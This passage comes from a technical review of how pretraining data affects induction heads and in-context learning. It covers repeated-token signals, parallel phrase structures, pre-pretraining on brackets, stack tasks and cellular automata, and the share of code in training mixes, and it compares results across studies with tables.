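which gives x ≈ 0.76. Snippets would then fill about 24% of the slots, and the natural-only model would have seen about 30% more natural text than the others. If the program had instead packed the snippets tightly alongside natural text, they would have made up only about 1% of the tokens.

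The perplexity results support the larger estimate. Sabry and Belz varied the length of the random span in trials at 0.13B with an initial rate of 25%. Forward snippets raised perplexity from 21.8 to 23.8 with a 5-token span and to 24.0 with a 500-token span. The longer snippet has about 90 times as many tokens, so with tight packing it should have displaced far more text and raised perplexity much more. The increases were nearly equal, which suggests that each snippet took up a whole slot regardless of its length.

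The experiment therefore shows that training on these snippets was worse than using the same compute to train on more of the Pile, but it can't show whether practice at copying helps or harms few-shot learning when the amount of natural text stays the same.

### Spoiling phrases that follow the same template

Natural text rarely contains anything like a few-shot prompt, but it often contains pairs of phrases with the same structure. A medical article might mention "mortality rates again in 2015" and later "infant mortality in 2013". In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call such a pair a parallel structure. They suggest that models learn to use examples in a prompt partly by learning to predict the second phrase from the first.

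To detect these pairs automatically, they treated each phrase as a small prediction task in which the model gets the beginning and has to supply the last token. If two phrases follow the same template, training on one should make the other easier to predict. They therefore gave the smallest GPT-2 model one gradient step on the earlier phrase and measured the change in its prediction for the later one:

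strength = ln p(last token, after the step) − ln p(last token, before the step)

If the step raises the probability of "2013" from 1% to 1.2%, the strength is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. For a small step, the strength is roughly the step size multiplied by the dot product of the two phrases' gradients. This measure resembles an influence function without the curvature correction.

Testing every pair separately would have taken too long, so Chen, Zhao and colleagues updated the model on 128 earlier phrases at once. This identifies a stretch of text that helps with the later phrase, but not which phrase in it is responsible. On 10,000 samples, the shortcut's scores correlated at 0.71 with those from separate updates. The model's context included at most 12 tokens before the end of the later phrase and usually left out the earlier phrase, so any improvement had to come mainly from the update to the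 model's weights.

In the strongest pairs, they then replaced the last token of the later phrase with a random one, so "infant mortality in 2013" might become "infant mortality in lamp". They made four versions of the text, affecting between 5% and 20% of the candidate phrases, and averaged the results. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random places.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues took pretrained GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters and trained them further on the altered text, because training from scratch would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows how an existing ability changes when the text changes, but not whether the ability would have developed without parallel phrases.

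They tested few-shot accuracy on nine tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or repeating the input, with 64 to 128 examples in each prompt. Spoiling parallel phrases lowered accuracy by 51% on average across the four model sizes, while spoiling random places lowered it by about 2%. The table gives accuracy in percentage points above guessing for the two middle sizes.

| Further training on | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large |
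|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 34.8 | 38.6 |
| Text with random tokens spoiled | 34.9 | 42.6 |
| Text with parallel phrases spoiled | 16.7 | 24.3 |
| Text with parallel phrases spoiled, except exact repetitions | 20.8 | 28.6 |

The smallest model lost the most accuracy, about 70%, while the two largest lost just under 40%. To check whether the models had simply become worse at the tasks, Chen, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned them, training them directly on 128 examples of each task. The models then performed almost equally well whether their earlier training text had contained spoiled parallel phrases or spoiled random tokens, so the damage was mainly to learning from the prompt.

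The control, which added random noise elsewhere in the text, leaves another explanation open. A few-shot prompt is a series of parallel phrases, and in the altered text the strongest parallel phrases always ended in nonsense. The models may have learned that such patterns are unreliable, rather than lacked the material to learn from. Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose random replacements partly because they wanted the models to unlearn the pattern, and noise elsewhere does not have that effect.

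### More than exact repetition

An exact repetition is one kind of parallel phrase, and the most obvious one for an induction head to use. To test whether repetition explained the whole effect, Chen, Zhao and colleagues left pairs of phrases that ended in the same two tokens intact, then spoiled the strongest remaining pairs. Accuracy still fell by 38%, so phrases that share only a template also matter. But they never spoiled the exact repetitions alone, so the experiment cannot show how much repetition contributes by itself or which kind matters more.

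Accuracy at repeating the input fell by 82%, although the training text still contained all its exact repetitions. Chen, Zhao and colleagues infer that models transfer what they learn from one kind of parallel phrase to another. The result would also fit the alternative explanation, since a model that has learned not to rely on patterns in the context should also get worse at copying.

They made a similar comparison with tokens that become easier to predict when the model sees the whole context. Corrupting these tokens, except those in parallel phrases, lowered accuracy by 17.5%. A long-range connection alone therefore seems to matter less than a shared template. The phrases in a parallel pair were 343 tokens apart on average, so these patterns also train a model to use distant text.

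Some of the pairs that Chen, Zhao and colleagues detected were formatting patterns, such as a blank line followed by a year, or recurring punctuation and line breaks. Markup and tables probably contain many such pairs. The rows of an HTML table share a template even when every cell holds a different number. These templates could help few-shot learning even where structured text does little for exact copying. The researchers did not test this, since they used text from web pages and did not compare formats.

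### Withholding the signal from tokens that can be copied

In a paper that first appeared as *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, Şahin and colleagues left the text intact and changed which tokens the model learned to predict. They left a token out of the loss if it completed a pair that had already occurred in the same context. In "the Dursleys … the Dursleys", the model still learned to predict the second "the", but not the second "Dursleys". Every token still served as context. They trained the model for 20,000 steps on 40 billion tokens, of which about 28 billion counted towards the loss.

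This suppressed copying. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with one in the altered model. Accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66%. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the altered model, six worked against copying by lowering the probability of the token that a copying head would promote, compared with two of the top ten in the normal model.

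To check whether training on fewer tokens was enough to weaken the model, Şahin and colleagues trained a control that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the control's loss on ordinary text was 2.70 nats, almost the same as the normal model's 2.67, while the model that could not learn from copyable tokens was at 3.76. They did not continue the control to the end of training.

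Average accuracy changed little on few-shot tasks that require more than copying, as the 1-billion-parameter results described earlier showed. With 2.8 billion parameters, the altered model scored 25.2% and the normal one 23.0%. But the differences on individual tasks were large. The altered model was better at forming plurals and past tenses but much worse at classifying news articles or the sentiment of a review. It also did worse on most tasks where the answer is a word from the question. When the task was to choose the first of three words, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal model.

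The correct label can appear in the examples by chance, which gives a copying model an advantage. When Şahin and colleagues removed all examples with the correct answer, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1% at 1 billion parameters. They take this as evidence that the altered model is better at learning the tasks, but the test also favours it for another reason. Tokens that complete a repeated pair never counted in its training, so it had learned to expect new continuations. This helps when the right answer never appears in the examples. For example, if a review is positive and all the examples are negative, a model can answer correctly by avoiding the label already in the prompt, without any understanding of sentiment. At 2.8 billion parameters, the altered model scored 87% on this version of the sentiment task and the normal model 21%. On the ordinary version, the altered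 model scored 29% and the normal model 62%.

The result suggests that a model can develop much of its few-shot ability with very little reward for exact copying. This fits with Chen, Zhao and colleagues' finding, because phrases with the same template but different words still counted towards the loss. A stricter version also left pairs of similar tokens out of the loss, and its average few-shot accuracy was 10.9%, about half that of the normal model. This may be because the stricter rule removed much of the signal from phrases that vary slightly. But it removed more than half of all tokens from the loss, so a general shortage of training could also explain the fall.

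In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) both strengthened and weakened the same kind of signal. They estimated how strongly each token in the training text affected the heads of a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, and found a group of tokens linked to the induction circuit. Many were rare terms on their second or later appearance. They then trained new models with these tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount, using four models for each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads barely formed. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and became stronger. Normal models usually had one induction head, while those with a weight of four often had three.

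This design strengthens the heads without adding artificial text or replacing natural text. The result is good evidence that the signal from repeated tokens controls the circuit, at least in a very small model. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether the extra heads were useful.

### Why stronger heads did not bring better few-shot accuracy

In the Pythia experiments, duplicating influential text strengthened induction heads and increased how much context lowered the loss. Sabry and Belz's snippets strengthened the heads somewhat in the two smaller models but did not improve few-shot accuracy. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ in at least four ways.

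The most important difference is probably the measure, since copying improves late-token loss much more directly than few-shot accuracy. When Şahin and colleagues repeated their runs with new seeds, the normal model's token-loss difference settled at about 0.42 nats, while the altered model's stayed near zero and then became negative. Yet both models' few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time, after step 3,000. Sabry and Belz reported overall loss but not loss by position, so their snippets might have improved the loss-based measure without anyone noticing.

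The snippets were also random tokens, whereas the Pythia experiments added natural documents or text generated from their structure. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The token-level heads are vital for repeating nonsense, while the concept-level heads matter for tasks such as translating words. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. Random tokens form no words, so the snippets probably trained only the token-level heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that snippets with more linguistic structure might work better.

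Most of the snippets may also have come too late to affect when the heads formed. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads should start to form at about 110 million tokens with the batch size and context length that Sabry and Belz used. Sabry and Belz trained their smallest model on 2.6 billion tokens and their largest on roughly 20 billion. If the formula holds for these models, more than nine-tenths of the snippets arrived after the heads would have started to form even without them. The Pythia experiments, by contrast, inserted their text during the period when the heads form.

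Finally, the two experiments barely overlap in model size. The Pythia models had 14 to 160 million parameters, and the only snippet models of comparable size were those with 130 million, which hardly used the examples in their prompts. The clearest few-shot difference appeared at 1 billion parameters. At that size the snippets had not produced more copying heads than natural text, so the result is little evidence of whether more copying heads help. A better test would train both models on the same natural text, add the snippets before the heads form, and measure few-shot accuracy and loss by position in the same runs.

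## Training on formal languages and algorithm output before natural text

Sabry and Belz mixed copying exercises into natural text, and most of the exercises probably came after the induction heads had started to form. Other researchers first train a new model briefly on artificial sequences that follow strict rules but have no meaning, such as strings of brackets, and then train it on ordinary text. Some call the first stage pre-pretraining and others call it procedural pretraining. The sequences contain no words or facts, so if the model later learns English faster, the benefit must come from the sequences' structure or from a side effect of the extra training, such as better-scaled weights.

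The first stage usually makes up between 0.1% and 5% of training. Brackets and English words need different tokens, so most researchers then replace the embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) with random ones, and keep the attention heads and MLPs. These are some of the sequences they use:

| Data | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets | `( [ { } ] )` | The bracket that opened last closes first |
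| Crossing brackets | `( [ { ] ) }` | Every bracket closes, in any order |
| Copying | `1 2 3 1 2 3` | The second half repeats the first |
| Stack task | `1 2 3 P : 2 1` | List what is left on the pile |

In the stack task, the numbers go onto a pile one at a time, and each P removes the top one. Here P removes the 3, so the model has to answer "2 1", reading from the top down.

### Brackets help more than copying

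Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, compared four formal languages: the first three in the table and a version of nested brackets with only one kind of bracket. They expected a language to help if its symbols depend on one another hierarchically, as words do in a sentence with embedded clauses, and if a transformer can learn a rule for it that still works on longer strings. They judged the second condition by whether a program that mainly counts tokens can recognise the language. For crossing brackets, the program only has to count how many of each kind are open. For several kinds of nested bracket, it would also have to match each closing bracket to its opening one. Copying meets neither condition.

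The models had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of web text after each kind of first stage. The retrieval test measures a model's loss on a list of words when the list appears a second time in a short story. The grammar test (BLiMP) measures how often a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one.

| First stage | Loss on web text (nats) | Retrieval loss (nats) | Grammar (%) |
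|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 3.393 | 71.0 |
| One kind of bracket | 3.760 | 3.373 | 71.7 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 | 3.338 | 71.9 |
| Crossing brackets | 3.741 | 3.297 | 71.8 |
| Copying | 3.792 | 3.341 | 71.4 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 3.409 | 71.2 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 3.354 | 71.0 |

All three bracket languages lowered the loss on web text, while copying raised it slightly. Copying did improve retrieval, so the model seems to have learned something about repetition that did not help with ordinary text. Sabry and Belz's forward snippets also made models worse at predicting ordinary text. Crossing brackets improved retrieval more than copying, but the typical probability of the right word was still only 3.7%, up from 3.4%.

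These results support the first condition better than the second. Nested brackets fail the second condition but did almost as well as crossing brackets, and better than a single kind of bracket, which meets both. The main advantage of crossing brackets was speed, as they worked best after 500 training steps (about 33 million tokens), whereas nested brackets needed about 1,000. Training for longer on either made the model worse at English.

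Hu and colleagues tested whether simpler statistics could explain the benefit. They generated strings with the same frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples as the crossing brackets, but without the bracket rule. All of these strings helped less than the crossing brackets, though they helped more when they preserved more of the statistics. The long-range dependency between opening and closing brackets therefore seems to matter.

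In a larger run, a model with one billion parameters trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. When it first trained on about 30 million tokens of crossing brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. Loss falls slowly late in training, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in tokens. In the smaller models, a loss 0.039 nats lower (about 1%) corresponded to needing about 31% fewer tokens. The run was also short compared with the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, which would be 20 billion tokens for this model.

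### Testing whether the bracket heads stay in use

Hu and colleagues suspected that the heads a model forms for brackets later handle the structure of English sentences. They tested this in three steps:

1. After the first stage, a pruning algorithm removed half of the attention heads while trying to keep the model good at predicting crossing brackets. The remaining half are the heads that matter most for brackets.
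2. They went back to the complete model and trained it on web text.
3. They then kept only the bracket heads. They replaced the output of every other head with its average, so that it no longer responded to the text, and measured the loss and the grammar score.

One control kept the same number of heads, chosen at random, and the other kept the half that the pruning algorithm had removed. The model did better with only the bracket heads than with either control (p well below 0.001), though not as well as with all its heads. The second control is the closest to an ordinary ablation, since it switches off the bracket heads and leaves the rest. Its poor result suggests that the model still needs the bracket heads for English.

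The grammar scores also suggest that different heads handle different parts of grammar. Keeping only the bracket heads lowered scores for morphology (the forms of words) more than those for syntax and semantics. The first stage had improved morphology too, so it must also have helped heads that were not important for brackets.

The controls don't rule out that the pruning algorithm may have picked some heads because they matter more in any model of this design, for example due to their layer. Keeping the same heads in a model that was never trained on brackets would show how much of the advantage comes from their position.

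### Different rules improve different skills

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested specific skills, because a lower loss on web text doesn't show what a model has learned from the first stage. They used tiny transformers, most of them with two layers of four heads. In the recall task, the model reads 30 pairs of markers and values, sees one marker again, and has to give its value. Ordinary addition keeps the digits in the usual order, while reversed addition puts the last digit first, which makes carrying easier. The table gives average accuracy in percent over ten random seeds.

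| First stage | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 kinds | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Crossing brackets, 8 kinds | 9.6 | 67.7 | 90.1 | 84.1 |
| Stack task | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Copying | 18.8 | 54.7 | 42.7 | 19.9 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 93.5 |
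| Cellular automaton | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

No single kind of data was best for every skill, and many kinds made some skills worse. Training on nested brackets made recall almost perfect, but training on crossing brackets did not improve it at all. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues have no explanation for this difference. Hu and colleagues found that the two kinds of brackets affected performance on web text similarly.

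The poor result for copying on recall is surprising, because an induction head could solve the recall task. To find out where the useful training was stored, they transferred only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, and reset everything else to random values. These are the results for recall:

| First stage | Whole model | Attention only | MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
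| Stack task | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Removing duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets, 4 kinds | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Training on copying taught the attention heads something very useful for recall, but other parts of the model interfered. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues suggest that these parts were the MLPs, but they may have been the embeddings, which the researchers reset at the same time. The benefit of training on nested brackets depended on keeping the parts of the model together. The models trained on copying probably formed induction heads, but this is not certain because the researchers did not measure prefix-matching scores.

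The MLPs alone showed little sign of useful structure. Transferring only the MLPs never clearly beat starting from random weights on recall, addition, reversed addition or sorting. But trained MLPs could work well with attention weights from a different model. A model with attention weights trained to remove duplicates and MLPs trained on a cellular automaton scored at least 80% on all four tasks, which neither source model did by itself.

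### Three sharp heads carry the benefit

Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, narrowed the benefit down to a few heads. They measured how widely each head spreads its attention, using its entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the attention weight on one token. A head that attends to only one token has an entropy of zero, and a head that attends equally to n tokens has an entropy of ln n. After training first on the stack task and then on recall, five of the eight heads had an entropy of about 0.8, equivalent to attending equally to about two tokens. The other three had an entropy of about 3.0, equivalent to about 20 tokens.

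Jiang and colleagues then transferred only three attention heads from the weights at the end of the first stage. Averaged over ten random seeds, models given the three lowest-entropy heads did as well as models given all the attention weights, and sometimes better. Transferring the three highest-entropy heads instead gave about the same performance as having no first stage.

Sharp attention alone was not enough to match the transferred heads on recall. A model trained without a first stage, with three of its heads pushed to an attention entropy of 0.8, did much worse than a model with the three transferred heads. The benefit probably depends on which tokens a head attends to.

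The researchers identified the sharp heads only after the models had learned the final task, so they could not have used entropy to choose in advance which heads to keep. They also ran this test only on tiny models and algorithmic tasks. The result is strong evidence that a first stage can build a few reusable heads, but not that the same few heads explain the gains on natural text.

### Savings on text and code

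Jiang and colleagues also measured how much ordinary data a first stage could replace. Their first stage used simple tasks such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or combining two lists. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used patterns on a grid. The last column gives the amount of data needed to match the final loss of a model without a first stage.

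| Study | Parameters | First stage | Ordinary training data | Share of data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 2.1 million tokens | 655 million tokens of web text | 55% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 2.1 million tokens | 1 billion tokens of code | 67% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 124 million | 10.4 million tokens | 1.6 billion tokens of mathematics | 86% |
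| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 82 million tokens | 6.6 billion tokens of web text | 66% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 82 million tokens | 10.5 billion tokens of code | 75% |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | 164 million tokens | 98 billion tokens of educational web text | about 63% |

The token savings are large at every model size. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, they were smaller for the larger models, but those models also trained on more data, so size may not be the reason. The largest model in the table saved more than a third of its tokens even though it trained on well over 20 tokens per parameter.

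A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change by the same rule, each according to the state of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used a small random neural network as the rule and drew a new one for each sequence. The model was trained to predict how a series of 12-by-12 grids would continue. As with Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, it had to infer each rule from the context.

After this first stage, the models had 22 times as many heads with unusually high prefix-matching scores as untrained models. But untrained models have hardly any such heads, and only by chance, so the ratio could be large even if the trained models had few. Lee and colleagues did not report whether these heads remained after training on natural text, or whether the models formed more of them than they would have without the first stage.

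The best kind of automaton depended on the text the model trained on next. The researchers measured regularity by how far a file-compression program could shrink the data. The code dataset shrank to about 32% of its size and web text to 60–70%. Automata whose output shrank to 30–40% helped most before code, and those whose output stayed above 50% helped most before web text. A model may therefore learn more from a first stage that is about as predictable as the text it will see later, although compression captures only part of what makes two kinds of data similar.

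Two studies have conflicting results on which weights matter for natural language. When Lee and colleagues reset parts of the model after the first stage, resetting the attention weights did the most harm, while resetting the MLPs improved performance on web text. Jiang and colleagues found that attention mattered most for pure code but MLPs most for English. With only the MLPs transferred, their small model needed 42% of the web text. The two studies used different first stages and model sizes, and no experiment has yet shown which difference explains the conflict.

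A first stage may also help when the natural text is poor. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, added random noise or other corruption to the text used to train a one-billion-parameter model. With a first stage of 65 million tokens, the model needed up to 49% less natural text. It gradually reduced the attention between corrupted tokens as it trained, rather than ignoring them from the start. The first stage therefore seems to have changed how the model learned later, as well as what it could do at the start.

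### What lasts through long training on natural text

Most of these models trained on fewer than 20 billion tokens of natural text, so the models trained only on natural text might have caught up with more training. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a 254-million-parameter model on about 109 billion tokens, more than 400 per parameter. They compared training with no first stage to training that began with about 2.5 billion tokens of logical proofs, brackets or simple algorithms.

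By the end of training, the differences in loss were tiny. Perplexity was 11.18 without a first stage and 11.07 after either logic or brackets, a gap of about 0.01 nats. All four models also ended with similar scores on the grammar test that Hu and colleagues used. They had all reached about 80% after 10 to 25 billion tokens. The grammatical advantage of brackets may therefore be mostly that the model learns grammar sooner.

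The models differed more on 17 simple language tasks, such as changing the form of a word. The model trained first on logic averaged 87.4%, compared with 80.3% for brackets, 77.3% for no first stage and 76.8% for algorithms. However, Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model with a first stage had reached 80%, which favours those models, and they did only one full run for each condition.

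The logic model also differed internally from the model without a first stage. Its activations varied along fewer directions, and its middle layers remained unlike the other model's. When Cheng and colleagues removed 40% of each model's weights, accuracy on the language tasks fell by 14% for the logic model and 25% for the other. So a first stage can still affect a model after 100 billion tokens, even when it hardly changes the loss.

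Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found a similar mismatch between loss and skills. They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on 2.7 billion and 7.2 billion tokens of web text, some after a first stage on the stack task. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions that combine several facts, such as where the director of a certain film was born. The loss on web text was about the same with and without the first stage in the smaller model, and slightly worse with it in the larger one. Even so, the smaller model gave better answers on all three sets of questions. The scores measure how well the words in an answer match the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100:

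| Training of the 135-million-parameter model | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 38.1 | 41.3 | 50.4 |
| Stack task, then web text | 42.0 | 43.5 | 51.2 |
| Web text, then stack task | 37.9 | 40.6 | 50.0 |

Training on the stack task halfway through gave smaller gains than training on it first, and training on it last gave none, even at the best of three learning rates. The advantage of doing it first appeared at every checkpoint tested, so it lasted through billions of tokens of natural text.

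The gains came mainly from questions in which one answer leads to the next, as when the model must identify the director before it can find the birthplace. Questions that compare two separate facts showed no consistent gain. In a more controlled test, models read the links of a ring of ten items in random order and had to say which item came one to four steps after a given one. A single step requires the kind of lookup that an induction head performs, and more steps require a chain of lookups. Models trained first on the stack task learned to answer questions of every length almost perfectly, while models trained only on text still made mistakes on four-step questions.

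A small change in the rule could remove the benefit. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues kept the same input sequences but turned the pile into a queue, so that P removed the oldest item instead of the newest. Models trained on the queue had a similar loss on web text but answered questions worse than models with no first stage.

Most of this evidence comes from English. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) investigates whether such gains carry over to multilingual training.

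### Reusable structure or better-scaled weights

How well a transformer learns depends strongly on the size of its initial weights. A first stage might therefore help by changing the weights to a better size, without teaching the model any reusable mechanism. The timing results do not rule this out, because better initial weights would also help only at the start.

The failure of random strings in Hu and colleagues' experiments shows that training on just any data is not enough. It does not rule out the possibility that brackets help by changing the size of the weights, because random strings contain no pattern to learn and so may not change the weights in the same way.

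As a more direct test, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the trained weights within each layer before the second stage. This keeps the weights' sizes but destroys any mechanism they encode. For each task they used the first stage that had worked best. The last column shows the share of the first stage's benefit that survived the shuffling.

| Task | Trained weights | Shuffled weights | No first stage | Benefit kept |
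|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9% | 17.2% | 11.3% | 7% |
| Addition | 87.8% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 7% |
| Reversed addition | 90.1% | 82.9% | 76.4% | 47% |
| Sorting | 98.7% | 94.2% | 82.7% | 72% |
| Predicting a word in a children's story | 41.6% | 41.1% | 40.2% | 64% |

For recall and addition, nearly all of the benefit came from the precise arrangement of the weights. For sorting and the stories, most of the benefit remained after the weights were shuffled, so their size may explain a large part of it. The stories are the only natural language in this test, but the total benefit on them was just 1.4 percentage points in a very small model, so the 64% is rough.

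Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues ran a similar test on the ring questions, using shuffled weights and random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. Both did somewhat better than an ordinary random start, but much worse than the intact weights on longer chains. On this task, too, the size of the weights accounts for some of the benefit but not most of it.

For larger models and natural text, the best evidence comes from Lee and colleagues. A model trained first on automata did better than one whose initial weights only imitated simple statistics of the automata-trained weights, so those statistics don't fully explain the results. Unequal amounts of training can't explain them either, because the researchers counted the first-stage tokens when calculating how much faster the models learned, and gave different kinds of first stage the same number of tokens, updates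 and computation.

In Hu and colleagues' control, a first stage of 500 steps on other web text achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in loss that crossing brackets did, and saved more than 3,000 steps of later training. An extra 500 steps of web text would not normally help so much. It probably did here because the learning rate restarted from a low value in the second stage, which may have helped whatever the model had learned in the first. The restart could also explain some of the benefit of brackets, though brackets improved the grammar score, which web text did not. A restart cannot explain the gains from cellular automata, since Lee and colleagues also gave a model a first stage of natural text. Even with ten times as many tokens in that stage, its final perplexity was about 5% worse than after the automata.

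## Program code: comparisons of training mixes, and heads that specialise in code

Brackets and stack tasks imitate part of the structure of program code, but real code also has names, comments and long stretches of repeated syntax. Code usually makes up 10–30% of the text used to pretrain a general-purpose model, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers vary this share and compare the finished models' test scores, nearly always without examining their attention heads. Others examine the heads of small models without varying the training mix. The two sets of results should be kept separate, because a better test score doesn't show which heads changed, and a head that is useful for code may have formed mostly on other text.

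### Taking code out of the mix

Zhao and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models, which replace the usual MLP with a set of smaller "expert" networks and send each token to only a few of them. Using a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, they trained one model on the full mix and another on the mix without code. The second model got proportionally more of everything else, so both trained on the same number of tokens. "Code" here means standalone programs without comments. Pages that mix code with explanation, such as programming notebooks and question-and-answer pages, stayed in both mixes.

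The model trained with code was much better at programming but scored 14.4% lower on average across the mathematics tests. It scored 47% lower on OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) and 23% lower on MATH (competition problems), while its score on GSM8K (school word problems) barely changed. It also scored about 2% lower on two tests of everyday reasoning.

Four other pairs of models show more moderate differences. Two pairs are smaller mixture-of-experts models and two are ordinary transformers. Each cell shows the percentage score with code, then without it. The averages are calculated from the individual test scores, because some of the averages that Zhao and colleagues print do not match those scores.

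| Model | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | Average, mathematics | Average, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 33.8 / 35.9 | 29.4 / 16.9 |
| 16 experts | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 31.3 | 28.0 / 15.6 |
| 5 billion parameters | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 42.5 / 43.9 | 34.1 / 22.2 |
| 1 billion parameters | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 | 20.1 / 11.0 |

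Removing code raised the mathematics average by only one or two points and lowered the programming average by 9 to 13. All four models did better on OlympiadBench with code, which is the reverse of the main result. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe the two sets of results as consistent. Code lowered MATH500 scores in every pair, so that result is more dependable. Code also seemed to reduce the one-billion-parameter model's general knowledge, as it scored 33.9% on MMLU with code and 39.5% without, but the 16-expert model showed no such loss.

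Some of the harm may have little to do with code itself. If code makes up 20% of a mix and is replaced by proportionally more of the other sources, the model gets 25% more mathematics, books and web text. The experiment therefore measures the value of code relative to the data that replaces it, and Zhao and colleagues interpret it that way. It also compares only keeping all the code with removing all of it, so it can't show what share of code would be best.

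In a related experiment, they kept the amount of mathematics fixed but replaced part of it with more structured mathematics. To find this text, they trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary web text, then ran it on their mathematical documents. It tended to select solutions laid out in explicit, indented steps. With more of these in the mix, mathematics scores rose by 17.6% on average and programming scores fell by about 1%. Text that is only laid out like code may therefore improve performance on hard mathematics more than code does. But the selected documents were also about five times as long as the original ones and contained more steps of working, so the layout may not be the reason.

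Inside their models, Zhao and colleagues examined only which experts handled which text. When they removed code from training, the model sent programming questions to a noticeably different set of experts. This suggests that code helps shape how a model divides text among its experts. However, experts in separately trained models need not correspond one to one, so some of the difference could arise even if both models divided the text in the same way. The study did not examine attention heads, so it provides no evidence on whether code strengthens induction.

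### Varying the share of code

A second comparison from 2026, *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues), varied the share of code in smaller steps. It trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters, on 12 billion and 52 billion tokens respectively, using nine mixes in which code made up 25%, 35% or 45% of the text. At both sizes, models trained on more code were less accurate on commonsense questions (correlations of −0.86 and −0.98). Accuracy fell most on tests about physical situations, such as choosing the most plausible next event in an everyday scene.

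Other parts of the mix changed too:

| Code | Web pages | Curated text (such as Wikipedia and scientific papers) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
| 45% | 25% | 30% |

Each extra ten points of code came with 20 fewer points of web text, which would contain most of the material about everyday life. The loss of web text could explain the whole decline in commonsense accuracy. The evidence for the apparent benefits of code is weaker still. At one billion parameters, accuracy on questions about social situations rose with the share of code, but the correlation was only 0.51. With nine mixes, it would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Fan and colleagues measured the models' accuracy and confidence but did not examine their internals.

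*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models instead of training a full set of new ones, and estimated that the best share of code for natural-language tasks is 15–25%. This approach covers many more models than anyone could afford to train for one experiment, but those models also differ in ways unrelated to code, so the estimate is best treated as a range to test.

An earlier, much-cited estimate is close to the top of that range. According to Zhao and colleagues, *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi and colleagues, 2024) reported that about 25% code gave the best overall results, that high-quality synthetic code helped more than large amounts of web code, and that more than 75% code badly damaged performance on knowledge tasks. But Aryabumi and colleagues also counted HTML, CSS and Markdown as code. Much of that text is ordinary web writing with formatting, so it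 carries knowledge as well as structure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the earlier study found broader benefits. If they are right, "25% code" and "no code" refer to different kinds of text in the two studies, and the results conflict less than they seem to.

Another early study, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, 2024), dealt with the problem of displaced text by comparing two ways of including code. In the competitive setting, code replaced natural language while the total amount of data stayed fixed. In the additive setting, code was added to a fixed amount of natural language. More code improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with structured output, such as translating a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of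 the world.

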